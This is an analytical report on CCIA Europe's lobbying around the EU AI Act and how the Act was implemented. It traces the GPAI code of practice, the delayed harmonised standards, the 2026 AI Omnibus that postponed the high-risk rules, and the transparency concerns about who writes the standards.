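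CCIA argued that Parliament's proposed summary of copyrighted training data would amount to disclosing the whole open web and could reveal trade secrets. It also said that copyright holders could already reserve their rights under the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. The final Act requires a summary of all training content, not only copyrighted material. But under recital 107, the summary should be comprehensive without being technically detailed, for example by listing the main datasets and describing other sources. This is far less disclosure than CCIA had feared. The summary also addresses a gap in CCIA's argument about copyright, because a right to refuse is hard to enforce if an author cannot find out what a developer used.

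The European AI Forum, an entrepreneurs' group, took a position between CCIA and the legislators. *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023), published the day after CCIA's reaction, called the deal an important step towards legal certainty and a common framework. But the forum's president, Daniel Abbou, was critical of separating ordinary GPAI models from those with systemic risk. The forum thought the GPAI rules were softer in some respects than Parliament's original position.

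### Critics who found the law too weak

Human rights groups thought the legislators had conceded too much. After Parliament's vote in March 2024, IAPP quoted Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now as saying that the bans were "so full of loopholes" that they left some of the most dangerous uses legal. He also criticised exemptions for police and migration authorities. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International said that the EU had put industry and law enforcement ahead of people, and that the law lacked proper accountability and transparency.

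The complaint about police powers has little to do with CCIA, whose paper recommended limiting the ban on live biometric identification to public authorities. Other gaps in the Act do match CCIA's requests. The Act does not stop European companies from exporting systems that are banned in the EU, so people elsewhere can still be subjected to them. CCIA had argued that export controls belonged in other, internationally agreed legislation and that the AI Act's legal basis did not allow them.

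The two sides disagree most directly about Article 6(3). CCIA wanted exemptions so that the law would reach only truly high-risk systems, while some civil society groups saw them as a way for companies to opt out. Both describe the provision accurately. The provider judges its own system and has a financial reason to find it exempt. But it must record its assessment, and authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. How well this works will depend on whether the authorities check providers' assessments.

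### Where companies found the rules unclear

Later evidence suggests that the uncertainty was real and extended beyond CCIA's members. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. The interviews took place in September and October 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it. The researchers chose participants for their range of views, so the study cannot show how common each problem was.

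Most of those interviewed supported the risk-based approach but had trouble applying it. Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL called the definition of high-risk systems and the duties attached to it "neither understandable nor feasible to implement." An industrial engineering company said it was still waiting for the promised examples of where high risk begins. The Commission published its draft with many such examples the following spring, so part of this complaint may be out of date.

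Some companies also repeated CCIA's argument about models and uses. One European AI company told Hacker and colleagues that responsibility would be clearer if the law dealt only with products, because the company selling the product would then be responsible. Others found responsibility unclear because they depended on information from the model's developer. BMW wanted to know who must meet the copyright and cybersecurity duties after a company has fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular purpose) so heavily that it legally counts as a new model. The original developer may be the only one able to meet them.

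CCIA's position is awkward because moving duties from model developers to deployers would have suited its largest members but could have left companies like BMW with more obligations and no better access to the information they needed.

The transition rules also caused difficulty. Article 111(3) gives older models extra time to comply, but a small legal technology company that was adapting one model for several countries could not tell when an adapted version would count as new and lose that time. CCIA had asked for older models to stay exempt unless companies "substantially modified" them, which would have raised much the same question.

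Banks and manufacturers complained more about duplication. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90 percent with German risk-management rules the bank already followed. But SAP, the German software company, said it would rather comply with one European law than with 27 national ones if AI needed regulation.

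## What did CCIA Europe ask for after adoption, and what was delivered?

After the AI Act's adoption, CCIA Europe asked for clear guidance, a workable code of practice for general-purpose models, and technical standards that companies could use before the rules applied. The code came out more than two months late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, and the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

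### How the Act leaves detail for later

The Act states many duties as outcomes. For instance, a provider of software that ranks job applicants must ensure that the software has an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't set a score or prescribe a test. Companies have to look for such details in other documents.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal effect | What CCIA Europe asked for |
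|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines (Articles 6(5) and 96) | The Commission | Not binding | Clear guidance, in good time |
| Delegated acts (Articles 6, 7, 51 and others, under the procedure in Article 97) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Binding | No known request |
| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but a system that follows them benefits from a presumption of conformity | Standards before the deadlines |
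| Codes of practice (Article 56) | Independent experts, in the case of the general-purpose code, with the AI Office organising the work | Voluntary | A workable code that stays within the Act's scope |

Under a presumption of conformity, authorities start by assuming that a system that follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider can also use an approved code to show compliance, but Marcelin notes that only harmonised standards bring the presumption.

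CCIA Europe is not known to have called for delegated acts in 2024. In its 2023 position paper, it supported guidance and implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. In January 2026, it asked Parliament and the Council to exempt more systems by treating the four exemptions in Article 6(3) as examples instead of a complete list. Article 6(6) already lets the Commission add exemptions by delegated act, but the group did not suggest using that power.

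A lobby that wants legal certainty has reason to be wary of delegated acts. Meyers (2024) pointed out in *Implementing the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank Centre for European Reform, that the Commission can use them to add uses to the high-risk list and change which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk. A company could design a product that seems safe from heavy regulation, "only to see it become tightly supervised tomorrow." Meyers wanted the Commission to explain early whether and how it planned to use these powers.

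*Article 97*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended provision, requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before making such changes. Parliament or the Council then has three months to block the measure, or six if either wants more time. Article 7 limits new high-risk uses to the areas already in Annex III. The same powers also let the Commission remove uses from the list.

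### The code of practice for general-purpose models

CCIA Europe began work on the code before the drafters did. In September 2024 it released a study it had commissioned from Yann Padova, a legal expert, and Sebastian Thess. According to CCIA Europe's *Designing the AI Act Code of Practice* (2024), they recommended a key role for the companies that develop the models. They also advised the drafters to avoid subjects outside the Act, such as the EU copyright framework. But under Article 56 the code should cover the duties in Article 53, which include duties on copyright. The drafters could therefore hardly have left copyright out, although CCIA Europe could still object to particular measures.

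Padova raised similar points on 16 October at a roundtable that CCIA Europe organised. Model providers made up only 5 percent of the participants in the drafting process, according to CCIA Europe's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024). CCIA Europe thought this risked contradicting the Act, which it read as saying that providers should take part while others "may support" the process. But Article 56(3) says only that the AI Office "may invite" providers. And 5 percent of almost 1,000 participants is about 50, which is not obviously too few when so few companies develop these models.

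Meyers doubted that the drafters could properly assess the views of nearly a thousand participants in the time available, since the Act allowed only nine months between its entry into force and the finished code. The AI Office had first proposed a closed process, mostly for itself and the model providers, and then went to what he called the "opposite extreme." Still, he thought the first draft linked each part to the Act well.

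The first draft of the GPAI code appeared in November 2024 and the second on 19 December. That same day, CCIA Europe complained in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) that participants had only 10 days to review the first draft, and that it was unclear how the drafters had dealt with hundreds of responses within two weeks. It also said that the second draft revived ideas legislators had rejected, including compulsory third-party assessment, and warned that developers might not sign the code.

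Ten days is a very short time to review such a document, but longer consultations would have made the May 2025 deadline even harder to meet, and CCIA later complained about missed deadlines too. A third draft followed in March 2025 and the final version on 10 July, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission described the code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts had developed with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups.

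CCIA said on the day of publication that the final code still imposed a "disproportionate burden" and put signatories at a disadvantage to companies that did not sign. De Champris acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety and security measures but found them too prescriptive, for example on external evaluations. He thought the copyright section had become worse, with new complaint-handling mechanisms and specific requirements for search engines. He also pointed out that the AI Office's guidelines on applying the model rules were still missing. The Commission published them on 18 July, two weeks before the rules took effect.

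BSA (2025), another trade group, was more positive and saw "welcome improvements" that made the code more flexible and workable. Several members of Parliament thought late changes had weakened the code's provisions on public transparency and risk assessment. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes their complaint that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes. If that is true, providers had much more access than their 5 percent share of participants suggests.

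Companies also had more time than CCIA's statement implied. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) reported that the AI Office could not enforce the model rules until August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. Google and Amazon, both CCIA members, signed the code despite CCIA's fear that developers would stay away, although Meta refused.

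Parts of the code still needed explaining more than a year later. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on one commitment, about who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It contains a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarification.

### Why the standards were late

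The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, seven months before the political agreement. The request covered ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025. Meyers called that date unrealistic four months beforehand. According to Marcelin, the standards bodies missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, attributes the slow progress mainly to difficulty reaching consensus on what the standards should cover. The standards writers could not simply adopt international standards, because these tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals. A bank might use an international standard to manage the risk of losing money through a faulty credit-scoring system, but it would need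 something else to protect applicants from discrimination. The European Commission (2025) likewise described fundamental rights as a new challenge for product safety standards.

Companies also need time to apply a standard once it exists. *Making digital regulation work* describes a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, based on interviews with 23 AI providers, including Mistral. The study estimated that adopting one standard takes 6 to 12 months, and that CEN and CENELEC were considering about 35. Compliance would cost small and medium-sized companies at least €200,000 a year. The study called for fewer standards and a delay of at least 12 months.

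AI providers stood to gain from a delay, so their estimates may be too high. But even on the shortest estimate, a company would have struggled to apply a standard published in early 2026 by August that year.

For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested standards by October 2026. It pointed to the code of practice instead.

### From "stop the clock" to the AI Omnibus

Business groups began pressing for changes to the timetable well before the Commission was willing to consider them. On 17 January 2025, eight digital lobbies criticised the "significantly short deadlines" in a joint statement, Stieffatre reported in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*. It is unclear whether CCIA Europe was one of the eight.

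On 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels, CCIA urged them to "stop the clock" and postpone implementation until all the missing elements were in place. The rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect five weeks later, and Friedlaender said the EU needed "a pause to get the Act right." On 4 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period, and the rules took effect on 2 August as planned.

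By November the Commission had changed its mind about high-risk systems. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the plan for the AI Omnibus, gave new final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules would have applied sooner if the Commission decided that the necessary standards and guidance were ready. Companies would then have had six months to comply for Annex III uses, or 12 months for regulated products.

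This came close to CCIA's June request because it tied the deadlines to the availability of standards. But CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), published in January, called the mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and asked for fixed dates. CCIA had a reasonable case, because companies could not have known the deadline in advance, and six months was the shortest time in which the 23 providers thought they could adopt even one standard.

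CCIA made eight recommendations in the paper. Besides fixed dates, it wanted a 12-month grace period for the rules on labelling AI-generated content, mutual recognition of decisions by national authorities, and a formal duty for regulators to promote innovation. It also wanted to extend the simplified rules for smaller companies to companies of every size, which would have included its largest members.

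Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. In *AI Omnibus*, CCIA Europe called the postponement the "bare minimum" and regretted that negotiators had kept the duty to register exempt systems. De Champris complained of "political grandstanding" that had produced few results.

The group had nevertheless got what it requested most urgently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the fixed dates that CCIA had called appropriate in January. The law also lets companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect bias in all kinds of AI systems, as CCIA had wanted.

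CCIA did worse on labelling. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period for generative systems already on the market, and CCIA asked for 12 months for all systems. The legislators gave existing systems four months. They also extended the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, but not to all companies.

The European Parliament adopted the text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. That was six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

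### What was ready by December 2026?

The position in early December 2026 was mixed:

- General-purpose models: the rules apply, the code and guidelines are available, and the AI Office can enforce the rules against new models.
- AI-generated content: the transparency rules have applied since 2 August. The law firm Cobalt (2026) reports that the Commission has published guidelines and that a voluntary code on marking content exists. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December.
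- High-risk guidelines: these are late. Article 6(5) required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft that spring. It is unclear whether it has adopted a final version.
- High-risk standards: CEN and CENELEC published one in October, on quality management systems. As of that month, they were still developing the rest. A published standard brings a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

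The AI Omnibus also requires the Commission to write more documents. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that relax parts of the AI Act where product safety laws already give equivalent protection. Guidelines for companies that make products covered by those laws are due on 1 August 2027. Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after they reach the market is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

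### Do the delays bear out the 2024 warnings?

CCIA Europe was right when it said in February 2024 that much would depend on implementation. According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, late standards and slow preparations by member states made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Parliament and the Council therefore accepted the main reason CCIA had given for a delay.

They did not accept that hasty negotiations in 2023 had caused the problem, and the history of the standards offers limited support for that idea. Work on the standards began before the deal, and the main difficulty was getting the people writing them to agree. More time in the trilogue might have produced clearer requirements, but it would not have settled those disagreements or made national governments appoint authorities sooner. The stronger criticism is that legislators fixed the compliance date without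 knowing when the standards would be ready.

Critics point to the industry's own role in writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the process. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. The German AI Association represents businesses, but its study also found that large multinationals, often from outside Europe, dominated the committees.

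In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity that works by consensus. It said its officials advised the AI committee and reviewed drafts but did not write the standards. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. On balance between interests, it had pointed out in January 2025 that consumer, trade union and equality organisations were taking part, and that such groups were much more active than in other product safety work.

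If large technology companies do dominate the committee, they share some responsibility for the delays that CCIA used to argue for a pause. But neither the complaint nor the German study shows that companies deliberately slowed the work. Outsiders would find this hard to establish while the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes remain private. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).
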